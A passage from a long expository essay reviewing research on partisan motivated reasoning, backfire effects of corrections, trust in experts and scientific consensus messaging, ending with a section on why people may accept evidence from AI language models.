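Researchers have tested Van Bavel and Pereira's prediction that paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock and colleagues (2015) asked Americans factual questions whose answers favoured one party, such as how the economy had changed under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid people a smaller amount for admitting that they did not know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore seems to have come from people guessing or supporting their party rather than from firm beliefs.

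*Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning* (Khanna and Sood, 2018) used data tables like the one in the gun-control experiment. Some unpaid participants gave the welcome answer even though they had apparently worked out that the unwelcome one was correct. Payment made people more likely to report the unwelcome answer, but it also made their judgments of the study's credibility more biased. They accepted the result and then doubted the study, much as Williams's press secretaries concede a clear fact and argue about what it means.

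Kahan replies that payment changes the situation under study. Outside the laboratory, nobody pays voters for being right about gun control, but their friends may reward loyalty. An experiment that adds money may show how people reason as employees or investors rather than as members of a party.

The reply is reasonable if payment changes how people think. It is less convincing if payment only makes them report what they already believe, because their unpaid answers would then be a poor measure of belief. An experimenter could test this by announcing the payment only after participants have read the evidence, so that the money could still change what they report but not how they read it.

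Thaler's participants also had a financial incentive to be accurate, and their bias remained. But the incentive was so weak that a person could show loyalty at very little cost. Under Thaler's scoring rule, someone who moved their estimate from 50% to 60% after an uninformative message lost one point on average, or about one cent of their expected bonus.

UniDistance's *Der Preis der Identität* describes experiments with Kenyan and British football fans during the 2021/22 Premier League season. Supporters overestimated their team's chances, and they also avoided bets that would pay out if their team lost. Their avoidance of these bets shows that people can act loyally without holding a false belief, so an experimenter who looked only at their bets would overestimate how much loyalty had distorted their beliefs.

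### How much a small bias matters

The experiments that Williams cites as evidence against a difference between left and right also give a rough idea of how large partisan bias is. Ditto and colleagues' *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* reports an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it (0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives). This accounts for about 6% of the variation in people's judgments, some of which probably reflects prior belief rather than motive.

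Thaler's result makes it possible to estimate the effect of the motive alone. In Thaler's model, people reason as if they had received an extra piece of evidence for the conclusion they prefer:

odds after the evidence = motive factor × likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

A 9-point gap centred on 50% corresponds to a motive factor of about 1.2 for a welcome conclusion and 1 / 1.2 for an unwelcome one. If the doubter from the earlier examples starts at 20%, reads an expert statement with a ratio of 4.5, and dislikes its conclusion, their belief rises to 48%, compared with 53% without the motive. A believer who starts at 60%, reads the same statement, and likes its conclusion ends at 89% instead of 87%. Both people still move substantially towards the expert's conclusion, so a motive of this size is compatible with the parallel updating that Coppock found.

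A small bias could still matter if it recurred. Suppose two people both start at 50% and receive ten uninformative messages about the same claim. If one multiplies the odds by 1.2 after each message and the other divides them by 1.2, they end at 86% and 14%. This calculation assumes that the bias is equally strong every time and that no informative evidence corrects it. Either assumption could be wrong, and Thaler's participants received only one message per question.

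### An experiment that would measure the share due to motive

No experiment has yet combined real parties, equal knowledge, equal trust and repeated evidence. A researcher could begin with a factual question on which the parties have taken no position, such as whether a new method of treating water is safe. Participants would first watch an unfamiliar source answer a series of unrelated questions and learn which answers were correct, so that both parties' supporters would have the same reason to trust it. They would then state their belief about the water treatment.

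Next, the researcher would tell some participants, chosen at random, that their own party considered the treatment safe, and tell the others that the opposing party did. This news could reasonably change their beliefs, so the researcher would ask about their beliefs again before presenting any evidence. Everyone would then read the same statement from the source. If people gave it a likelihood ratio of 4.5 when it agreed with their party and 3.2 when it did not, the difference would be good evidence of identity protection, because neither knowledge nor the source's record could easily explain it.

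The experiment should take place in several countries. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence* notes that party and political values are so closely linked in the United States that researchers struggle to tell which people are defending. In countries with many parties, people with similar values often support different parties, so a researcher could test whether the bias follows the party or the values.

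Participants would also need to receive new evidence over several weeks to show whether the bias accumulates or fades. Suppose supporters of two parties ended up 6 points further apart than those who received the same evidence without learning the parties' positions. If the usual gap on comparable issues were 30 points, bias in weighing evidence might account for about a fifth of it. The researcher could let another randomly chosen group decide which statements to read, to include the effect of avoiding unwelcome news.

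## Does contrary evidence harden beliefs?

Showing people evidence does some good even if their motives weaken its effect, unless it backfires and strengthens the belief it contradicts. Many researchers came to expect backfire after a 1970s experiment with 48 students.

### The capital-punishment experiment

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Each study compared murder rates either between neighbouring states with and without the death penalty or before and after states adopted it.

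For each study, the students first saw only the result, then read about the methods and what critics had said. They rated the study's quality and how far their views had moved, on scales from -8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence an average of 1.5 for quality and the opposing study -1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies -2.1 and -0.3. The table shows how far the students said their views had moved. Positive numbers mean a move towards supporting the death penalty.

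| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Only the result that it deters murder | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Only the result that it does not | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Both studies, with methods and criticisms | +1.5 | -1.7 |

The two groups reported moving apart after reading the same mixed evidence. But when they had seen only the results, both groups reported moving toward each result. The split appeared after they read the criticisms, which gave them ready-made objections to the study they disliked.

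People's own reports of how far their views have moved are weak evidence of change, because they depend on remembering what they thought before. A supporter of capital punishment who has just found fault with an opposing study may feel surer and report a shift, yet choose the same point on an opinion scale as an hour earlier. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation on capital punishment when they asked people how far they had moved, but not when they measured attitudes before and after.

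The experiment also had no control group. All 48 students read the mixed evidence, so the results cannot separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of thinking hard about the death penalty. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that thinking about the topic was what mattered in such experiments. They found that moderate views only occasionally became extreme after mixed evidence.

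In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) repeated the original procedure with 118 people online. According to their online appendix, supporters again said they had moved towards the death penalty, by 2.6 points, and opponents said they had moved away from it, by 3.1. The original finding is therefore easy to reproduce by asking the original question. Guess and Coppock dispute only what it means, because they got a different answer when they randomly varied the evidence.

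### Weapons in Iraq

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported the best-known example of backfire. In four experiments, people read invented news articles that contained a politician's misleading claim and, in some cases, a correction. One article suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. The correction described the Duelfer report, in which an official American investigation concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no such weapons.

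About a third of conservatives who read the article without the correction believed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who also read the correction. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment with a similar result. The most right-wing participants believed more strongly that President Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue after reading that the cuts had not.

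This design is much better than the one from 1979 because it compares people who read a correction with people who did not. But the question about Iraq was an awkward test. According to a newspaper summary that Nyhan quotes in *Corrections research in Washington Post*, it concerned whether Iraq had hidden or destroyed its weapons before the invasion. A conservative could accept that inspectors had found no weapons and still infer that Iraq must have hidden them, though that would be a poor reading of the Duelfer report.

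### Tests on many issues

Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 polarised issues, chosen because backfire seemed most likely on them, and found it on none. Guess and Coppock report that an earlier version of this work found backfire on one of 36 issues. Even if corrections had no effect, chance would produce about one such result in 36 tests at the usual statistical threshold (36 × 2.5% = 0.9).

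Guess and Coppock's own three experiments used arguments and research findings instead of corrections. The first took place in June 2016, soon after a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, when Americans were arguing fiercely about gun laws. It used a nationally representative sample, and the other two used workers from an online labour market. The table shows the effect of unwelcome evidence on each side. Participant numbers for the last two experiments come from the later *Errata*.

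| Topic and participants | Supporters who saw evidence against | Opponents who saw evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gun laws (2,122) | Support fell by 7 points | Support rose by 2 points |
| A higher minimum wage (1,169) | Preferred wage fell by $1.70 | Preferred wage rose by $0.60 |
| Whether the death penalty deters crime (686) | Belief fell by 0.36 on a seven-point scale | Belief rose by 0.31 on a seven-point scale |

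All six changes are in the direction of the evidence, although the increases among opponents of gun laws and of a higher minimum wage could be due to chance. Across all measures, 23 of Guess and Coppock's 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the expected direction. The exception was tiny and well within the margin of error.

They also looked for backfire among people with extreme views, strong opinions or a particular party affiliation. The only hint of it was that people who said gun control mattered little to them became slightly more favourable to gun control after reading evidence against it. Theories of backfire predict it among people who care a lot about an issue, so this result probably arose by chance from testing many subgroups.

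Some people can backfire even when their group moves towards the evidence on average. If four fifths of a group moved 5 points towards the evidence and one fifth moved 5 points away, the average would still move 3 points towards it. Backfire in a minority should make opinions more spread out, and Guess and Coppock found little sign of this on gun control or the death penalty. They found some sign of it on the minimum wage, but opinions would also spread out if everyone moved towards the evidence and some moved further than others.

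Nyhan (2021) argues in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that later research and news coverage exaggerated the 2010 results, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

The remaining reports of backfire mostly involve special cases. Guess and Coppock cite two experiments in which correcting a vaccine myth made people already wary of vaccines less willing to vaccinate. That is different from making them believe the myth more strongly. Guess and Coppock also cite a study in which some messages about climate change had the opposite of the intended effect on Republicans. Another possible case is the heavy players of violent games in Seetahul and Greitemeyer's study, who moved away from research on the harm such games do. Backfire therefore seems rare, but researchers cannot yet predict reliably where it will occur.

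### Evidence in a hostile setting

Most of these experiments presented evidence politely to people alone at a screen. Guess and Coppock suspected that evidence might divide people more when the two sides were insulting each other. Kim (2025) tested this in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, using articles about the Affordable Care Act, the health law President Obama signed in 2010.

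The first of Kim's two experiments, in 2016, had no hostile element. It randomly assigned 1,514 Americans to read that the law was speeding up the growth of health costs, that the law was slowing that growth, or something unrelated. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards whichever conclusion they read. On average, the articles narrowed the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about 4 points out of 100. Weak evidence had less effect than strong evidence, but it did not make people's responses more partisan.

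The second experiment, in 2018, had 4,506 participants. Before reading an article, some party supporters wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote why they preferred it and disliked the other one. Kim also added insults to some articles, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic", without changing the evidence. Kim counted the setting as hostile if it included the insults, the task about disliking the other party, or both.

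| Average movement towards the article's conclusion | Calm setting | Hostile setting |
|---|---|---|
| When the conclusion suited the reader's party | 4 points | 7 points |
| When it suited the other party | 6 points | 3 points |

Reading the same evidence widened the gap between the parties by about 5 points in the hostile settings and narrowed it slightly in the calm one. Even in the hostile settings, unwelcome evidence moved people an average of 3 points in the direction it supported, so hostility produced polarisation but not backfire.

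Kim argues that partisan motives caused the difference, because random assignment made the groups alike in knowledge and values. The insults are weak evidence for this, since a reader may reasonably trust an author less for calling people idiots. The writing task is better evidence because it left the article unchanged. Republicans who had written about disliking the Democrats did not respond to a polite article in favour of the law, while those who had criticised their own party moved 6 points towards it. But listing the Democrats' faults could also have reminded Republicans of reasons to distrust claims that Democrats often make.

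The second experiment also had no group that skipped the writing task. Criticising their own party may have made people unusually open-minded, which would exaggerate the effect of hostility. This is less likely because participants in the first experiment did no such task and responded much like those in the calm setting. However, Kim studied only one issue in a hostile setting and did not measure how long the wider gap lasted.

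### Accepting a fact without acting on it

People can accept that a politician said something false and still intend to vote for that politician. In November 2015, when Donald Trump was seeking the Republican nomination, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed 1,776 Americans four true and four false statements he had made, including the false claim that vaccines cause autism (*Processing political misinformation*, 2017). The researchers then explained which statements were true and which were false. They never told some participants that the statements came from Trump.

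Trump's Republican supporters believed the false statements much less after the corrections, but their feelings about him and their intention to vote for him hardly changed. The small changes over the following week were similar whether or not participants had been told that the statements were Trump's, so attributing the false claims to him did him no measurable harm.

One explanation is that supporters do not care much whether a politician is accurate. Another is that they learned nothing new about Trump. Someone who already expects half of a politician's disputed claims to be false has no reason to change their opinion after seeing four true claims and four false ones.

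Aird and colleagues tested this with 370 Australians and statements by the leaders of the two main parties, Malcolm Turnbull and Bill Shorten. Some participants saw four false statements and four true ones, and others saw four false and one true. Support for the politician fell only when false statements outnumbered true ones, even among people who favoured his party. On a scale from 0 to 1, warmth towards him dropped from 0.48 to 0.39.

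Aird and colleagues describe an American experiment using statements by Trump and Bernie Sanders, in which the same imbalance between true and false statements reduced warmth only from 0.45 to 0.43. Swire's use of equal numbers of true and false statements may therefore explain part of the original result, but Americans still seem to have responded less. Aird and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because American parties are more deeply divided.

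People can also protect a politician by changing their minds about who is responsible. Kim cites the political scientist Martin Bisgaard (2019), who found that party supporters accepted facts about the economy but assigned credit or blame in ways that suited their party. Suppose everyone accepts news that lowers their rating of the economy by 20 points. If they hold the government half responsible, their rating of the government should fall by 10 points. But if its supporters hold it only 10% responsible and its opponents 80%, its rating falls by 2 points among supporters and 16 among opponents. In a survey about only the economy, the two groups' responses to the news would look identical.

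People can honestly disagree about how responsible a government is for the economy, since its effect is hard to know. It is clearer evidence of a motive when the same person holds the government responsible for good news but not for bad. Kim looked for a related pattern but instead found that attitudes to the health law changed along with beliefs about its costs. People's overall opinion of Obama did not change, but this was true whether the evidence was welcome or unwelcome. Health costs may have been too small a part of how people judged a president.

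People find it harder to shift blame when it is obvious who did wrong. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied Partygate, the scandal over gatherings at the British prime minister's office during COVID-19 lockdowns. A video about it unexpectedly became public during a nationally representative survey, so Onishi could see how opinions changed. Even supporters of the governing party became more critical of the government's handling of the pandemic, liked their party less and were less likely to say they would vote for it. Opposition supporters' views hardly changed, probably because their opinion of the government was already so low.

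This is useful evidence because the video reached people through ordinary news during a real political fight. But nobody randomly assigned people to see it, and other news from the same days may have contributed. Onishi expects people to show less bias when the misconduct is severe and well documented and when it is clear who is to blame. Partygate met all these conditions, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

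### Resistance without backfire

Some resistance has little to do with politics or identity. Aird and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read that police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a shop, and later that police no longer did. Most participants remembered the correction, but many still relied on the first report when answering questions about the robbery. More prejudiced participants mentioned the suspects' supposed background more often overall, but the correction had about as much effect on them as on others. People seem to have kept relying on the false report because it had become part of how they pictured the event.

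The effect of a correction can also fade. In Swire's experiment, a week after the corrections, people of all political views had partly gone back to believing the false statements. Someone who surveyed them only then might have concluded that they had rejected the corrections, when they had accepted and then partly forgotten them.

People may forget unwelcome evidence faster than welcome evidence, which would let a group keep its beliefs without rejecting a fact outright. The results so far conflict. Kim cites a study of an Obama campaign advertisement that initially made both Obama's and Mitt Romney's supporters more willing to vote for Obama, but the effect faded only among Romney's supporters. In Kim's own first experiment, the effects of both welcome and unwelcome articles had mostly disappeared after 80 days, and people remembered the facts in both about equally well. A difference could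 have appeared and vanished before then, so researchers would need to question people several times in the first weeks as well as months later.

Researchers would also need to ask people separately whether they accept the fact, who they think was responsible for it, and how they intend to vote. If belief in the fact faded first, repeating the correction might help. If people still accepted the fact but had come to blame someone else, repeating the correction would probably achieve little, and evidence about who was responsible would be more useful.

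## Does the authority of human experts help?

People usually get evidence about public questions from experts, and experts sometimes contradict each other. A juror may hear one doctor testify that a drug caused an injury and another that it did not. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice, someone who has no opinion on the subject or would not rely on the one they have, can reasonably believe one expert over the other. Hardwig had described a novice's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replies that a novice who cannot follow an expert's reasons may still have good reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good.

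### Five ways to choose between experts

The novice can listen to the two experts argue. The novice can't check much of what they say, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as modest evidence of greater knowledge, but warns that quick, smooth answers may come only from practice or coaching. People also tend to judge debates in favour of their own side. The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments thought of more objections to arguments they disliked, so they would probably also have thought that an expert they disagreed with had left more objections unanswered.

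Another method is to count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman argues that extra experts add no evidence if they would have agreed with the first one whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's followers would. Suppose each expert affirms a claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The table shows how much ten unanimous experts should raise the confidence of the doubter from the earlier examples, who starts at 20%.

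| What the doubter thinks of the ten experts | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They all copy one expert | 1.5 | 27% |
| They all judge independently | 58 | 94% |
| There is a 10% chance that they all copy one expert | 1.6 | 29% |

When experts are this unreliable, a slight suspicion that they copied each other removes nearly all the value of their agreement as evidence. Ten such experts working independently would all affirm a true claim less than 1% of the time, so unanimity itself suggests copying. The problem is much smaller if each expert is right 90% of the time, since the same suspicion still leaves the doubter 91% confident in the claim. A group that teaches its members to see scientists as both incompetent and conformist therefore gives them a reason to ignore a consensus.

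Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that experts who are not independent sometimes add something. For example, if surgeons copy a colleague because her patients recover, their copying is some evidence that she is good. Goldman himself thinks that scientists criticise each other enough for a novice to give weight to near-unanimity, though not to a small majority.

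Degrees, professional posts and ratings by other experts are also a form of agreement, since whoever awards a degree vouches for the holder's knowledge and methods. Someone who thinks universities belong to the other political side will discount all of these.

The novice can also ask what each expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But people may ask who paid for a study only when they dislike its result. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

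Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers' prediction was right. Car owners can similarly tell whether a mechanic's repair worked. Experts who have proved themselves this way can then train others and vouch for them.

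Group identity has little influence on whether people see an eclipse, but looking rarely settles the questions that divide political groups. Whether a gun law reduced crime depends on what would have happened without it, and a novice needs experts to estimate that. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further than these objections and argues that philosophers should stop searching for this kind of solution.

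### Disagreement about who is an expert

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) tested whether people agree on who the experts are. They showed about 1,500 American adults a description of an invented author whose credentials included a post at a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read that he considered climate change an established danger, and others read that he considered the evidence unsettled. Participants then said whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

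The researchers grouped participants by values instead of party. When the author called climate change an established danger, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to call him an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to call him an expert. The patterns were similar for authors who wrote about nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

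In Kahan's view, this explains why both sides can believe that science supports them. People who count only scientists they agree with as experts will find that most experts agree with them. Announcing a consensus would then do little good, because people would judge the scientists behind it the same way.

Prior belief could produce a similar pattern, just as it can when people judge studies. The percentages may also exaggerate how far apart people were, since they count how many people called the author an expert. Two people who put the chance that he is an expert at 60% and 40% will probably give opposite answers.

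The author's credentials make this explanation less convincing. Suppose that, based on those credentials, a doubter thinks the author is 95% likely to be a sound expert, who is right 90% of the time, and 5% likely to be an unsound one, who is right half the time. If the author then affirms a claim that the doubter considers 20% likely, the doubter should still think he is 91% likely to be sound. Even if the doubter considered the claim only 1% likely, that figure should be 80%. Many participants must therefore have given little weight to elite credentials from the start, or have lowered their opinion of the author by more than their beliefs justified. Asking them to rate him before they learned his position, as Celniker later did with research methods, would have shown which of these happened.

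### Telling people that experts agree

Other psychologists are more hopeful about telling people that experts agree. According to the gateway belief model (reviewed in van der Linden, 2021), people who learn that scientists agree about climate change become more likely to believe that it is happening and that humans cause it, and to worry about it. These changes increase support for action. In Scientific American's *How to Combat Distrust of Science*, proponents of the model claim that stressing expert agreement can "neutralize" polarising worldviews.

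Some support for the model comes from surveys. Van der Linden cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which perceived scientific agreement was the third-largest psychological predictor of belief in climate change. Kahan's account predicts the same correlation, because people who already believe in climate change would be more likely to count a scientist who agrees with them as an expert, so experiments are needed to show whether perceived agreement changes belief.

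The widest test so far, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024), randomly assigned 10,527 people to read a message saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, a longer version of it, or a control message. The table compares the first message with the control. The last column gives the chance that a random person who read the first message would score higher than a random person who read the control message, assuming that answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

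| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 53% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People changed their estimates of what scientists think much more than their own beliefs. Memory may explain part of the larger effect, since someone who has just read the figure 97% can repeat it without being convinced. The longer message added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this did not further increase worry or support for action.

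The result for public action is consistent with the gateway belief model. If about a fifth of the effect passed from each step to the next, an effect of 0.47 would shrink to about 0.09 for belief and 0.02 for support, close to what Većkalov and colleagues found. Their study was very unlikely to detect an effect as small as 0.02, and the data were only 1.6 times more probable if the message had no effect on support than if it had one. But the match does not confirm the model, because the researchers did not test whether one change caused the next.

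The participants also had little room to raise their estimates of scientific agreement. Većkalov and colleagues recruited them largely through social media, and 68% had a university degree. Before reading anything, they estimated on average that 85% of scientists agreed. The message might have a larger effect on people who start with a much lower estimate.

Right-leaning people and people with little trust in climate scientists changed their estimates more than others did, but they had also started further from 97%. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left probably moved further. Either identity protection or distrust could explain this difference, but neither stopped the message from working on the right.

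Some researchers think that consensus messages irritate conservatives. Skeptical Science, a website that collects research on climate communication, lists one experiment in which the message provoked reactance, the urge to resist pressure, in conservatives who dismissed climate change, and a reply that found no such reaction. According to Rode et al. (2022), the first experiment found that reactance reduced support for climate policy, but did not establish the message's total effect. If a message lowered support by two points through irritation and raised it by three through information, support would still rise overall.

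Rode et al. combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants to estimate the total effect on attitudes to climate change. The effect was positive but small (0.09 standard deviations) and did not differ reliably with people's politics. Irritation may therefore weaken the message for some people, but it does not usually make the message counterproductive.

Explaining what a scientific consensus is before describing what scientists agree on may help. Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding ‘Scientific Consensus’ May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs, but Not Climate Change* describes research in which this approach corrected beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food but worked less well for climate change. Identity could be the reason, since climate change divides American parties more than genetically modified food does. But people may also have heard the climate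 message more often, and Većkalov and colleagues found that consensus messages have less effect on people who already know them.

Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that information often has limited effects because it leaves people's identity or worldview unchanged. A conservative, for example, might respond better to an appeal to protect God's creation than to criticism of capitalism. Such an appeal could increase support for a climate policy, but it gives people no new evidence about whether the climate is warming.

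### Messengers from one's own group

A speaker from the audience's own side could help for two reasons. Hearing a fellow conservative accept climate science may reassure conservatives that they can accept it without leaving the group. The speaker's statement may also be stronger evidence. Suppose a Republican politician would affirm a climate claim with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, because doing so is politically risky. If a Democrat would affirm it with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 6 for the Republican and 1.5 for the Democrat. An audience that cared only about the truth should therefore learn more from the Republican's statement.

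Druckman and McGrath similarly argue that a liberal news outlet may gain credibility with conservatives by criticising a Democrat, because conservatives do not expect the criticism.

Kahan and colleagues found some evidence that the messenger matters in a 2010 experiment on vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer. They attributed arguments for and against the vaccine to invented experts who appeared to hold different values. Participants with opposing values disagreed less when the experts who seemed to share their values argued against the position people like them usually took. Kahan cautions that such tidy experiments rarely tell communicators what to do outside the laboratory, where people hear many speakers at once.

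A speaker from the audience's own party does not always help. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Zhou in which Republicans read one of eight messages calling for more government action on climate change. Each message came from either a Republican or a Democratic former congressman. None of the messages increased support for action, and three reduced it. But these messages promoted a policy, and people can accept a fact about the climate while opposing more government.

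Party endorsements can also matter less when people expect to explain themselves. In another experiment that Druckman and McGrath describe, Americans read about an energy law. Some were told that Democrats supported it, and others that Republicans did. Without further instructions, people favoured the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. When the researchers asked people to justify their view, the endorsements had no effect. This fits Kunda's finding that expecting to justify a judgment strengthens accuracy goals, but people may not think this way unless asked.

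Doctors have influenced behaviour as well as beliefs. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, found that 90% of 9,650 Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while the public's most common guess was 50%. The researchers gave the true figure to a random half of a representative sample of 2,101 people. Over the following nine months, vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher in this half than in the other half.

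That is a more practical result than most consensus messages have achieved. One likely reason is that many people had badly misjudged what doctors thought. The choice also concerned their own health, and Kahan expects accuracy to matter more in such personal choices than in political arguments.

Shared religion can also make an expert more persuasive. Chu, Pink and Willer (2021) found that unvaccinated American Christians trusted a medical expert more, and were more willing to be vaccinated, when they learned that he shared their faith. It is unclear whether clergy would have a similar effect, because the speaker in this experiment was a scientist and his medical knowledge may have mattered as much as his religion.

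In the climate experiments in *Feeling Our Way Through Misperceptions*, by contrast, corrections had the same effect whether they came from experts or from a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who study an issue together. Neither source clearly belonged to a political side, so we can learn little from this result about speakers from the audience's own party. But it suggests that replacing experts with ordinary citizens is not enough to overcome resistance.

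### Trust in scientists

Most people trust scientists. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in 2022 and 2023. On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.62 overall, and country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint. While 78% of people considered scientists qualified to do important research, only 57% considered them honest.

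Right-leaning people trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries. But in most of the countries studied, political orientation had no clear relationship with trust, and in a few, including Egypt and Nigeria, people on the right trusted scientists more. Being conservative therefore does not by itself make people distrust science. The difference between countries probably depends on what each country's parties and scientists have said about each other.

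Trust can also change quickly. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Pew Research Center found that 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. By October 2024, the figure was 66%, compared with 88% among Democrats. The surveys cannot show why. Republicans may have turned against scientists because their party did, or because they thought scientists had given bad advice about lockdowns and schools.

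An experiment by Zhang (2023) tested one possible cause, a scientific journal's political endorsement. In the summer of 2021, Zhang told a random selection of more than 4,000 Americans that *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. Learning this greatly reduced Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*, and they asked for fewer of the journal's articles about COVID-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

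A Trump supporter could reasonably conclude from the endorsement that the journal's editors have political aims, and perhaps wonder whether those aims affect what they publish about vaccines. Losing trust in scientists in general is harder to justify, because only a few editors made the decision. But someone who already suspected that most scientists were Democrats could treat the endorsement as further evidence. The endorsement made the journal less credible to the people it most needed to persuade, and brought it little benefit.

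### Whether experts are biased too

Deferring to experts helps people only if the experts are less biased than the public. They may not be, because they have political identities like everyone else and are skilled at finding arguments. But in the experiment on ambiguous laws described earlier, judges and lawyers mostly agreed with each other whatever their values, unlike law students and the public. Kahan and five colleagues (2016) tested 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public.

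In one problem, participants had to decide whether leaving water containers in the desert broke a law against littering. Some read that the containers were for immigrants crossing the border illegally, and others that they were for workers building a border fence. This detail should have made no difference to the meaning of the law, but it influenced law students almost as much as the public.

The judges disagreed about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana along the same lines as the public, so they were not unusually impartial people. Their resistance to bias seems to come from what Kahan calls professional judgment, the habits that people acquire through training and practice in a field. If so, a judge's opinion on the climate deserves no special trust. Experience may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to become judges, and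 students who read the law politically may be less likely to become judges.

Agreement among judges also doesn't prove that they are right. Lawyers learn the same methods from similar teachers, so their judgments are less independent than their number suggests. An ambiguous law may also have no correct interpretation to compare their decisions with. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges set aside the political detail than that they decided correctly.

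There is less research on scientists. Kahan reports that their political views correlate with their positions on disputed risks, but much more weakly than in the general public. Nearly all the studies asked scientists about subjects outside their own fields, where Kahan would expect their training to protect them less.

One older experiment did test scientists within their field. Koehler (1993) asked researchers who defended or attacked parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, to assess an invented experiment. Half read that it had found evidence of such abilities, and half read that it had not. According to Kahan, they rated the same methods more highly when the result supported their position.

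The sceptics had good reason to doubt a study that seemed to prove telepathy, since so much other evidence counts against telepathy. But many of these researchers had also built their careers on one side of the dispute, so a result against them threatened both their reputations and their beliefs. When the only experts on a claim are people whose standing depends on it, a layperson should give their agreement less weight than agreement among scientists who could have rejected the claim without losing their jobs.

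## Do people accept from a machine what they refuse from people?

A language model, an AI system that writes text in reply to text, has no career to protect and belongs to no party or church. Someone who thinks climate scientists are chasing grants might therefore accept facts from a machine that they would reject from a scientist. Researchers have found that AI systems can change beliefs that human persuaders usually fail to change, and have considered four explanations for this.

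One explanation is that the AI has better evidence, since a model can answer almost any claim on almost any subject, while a human expert knows one field well. Another is that people see the AI as neutral. If so, its advantage should shrink when people see it as partisan, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that it does become less persuasive. A third explanation is that the AI is patient and polite, and people don't lose face by admitting a mistake to it.

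The last explanation is that the change is partly an artefact of measurement. In the usual procedure, people write down their evidence for a belief just before rating it, which could distort the first rating. The statement they rate often includes that evidence, so they may lower their rating because one detail was wrong, even though they still believe the rest.

### Advice when no identity is at stake

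Psychologists have found that people sometimes prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's (algorithm appreciation), but also that they judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human's (algorithm aversion). *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studied how people treat a machine's advice when they have no reason to want a particular answer. The experiment showed 377 Americans 160 photographs of faces. Participants estimated the probability that each person was over 21, saw whether an AI rated the person more likely over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. The AI was an image-recognition model from 2018, not a language model.

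The AI correctly labelled people over 21 as "over" 82.5% of the time, and wrongly labelled people under 21 as "over" 30% of the time. An "over" label therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.825 / 0.3 = 2.75. The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule, assuming that the AI's errors were unrelated to the participants'.

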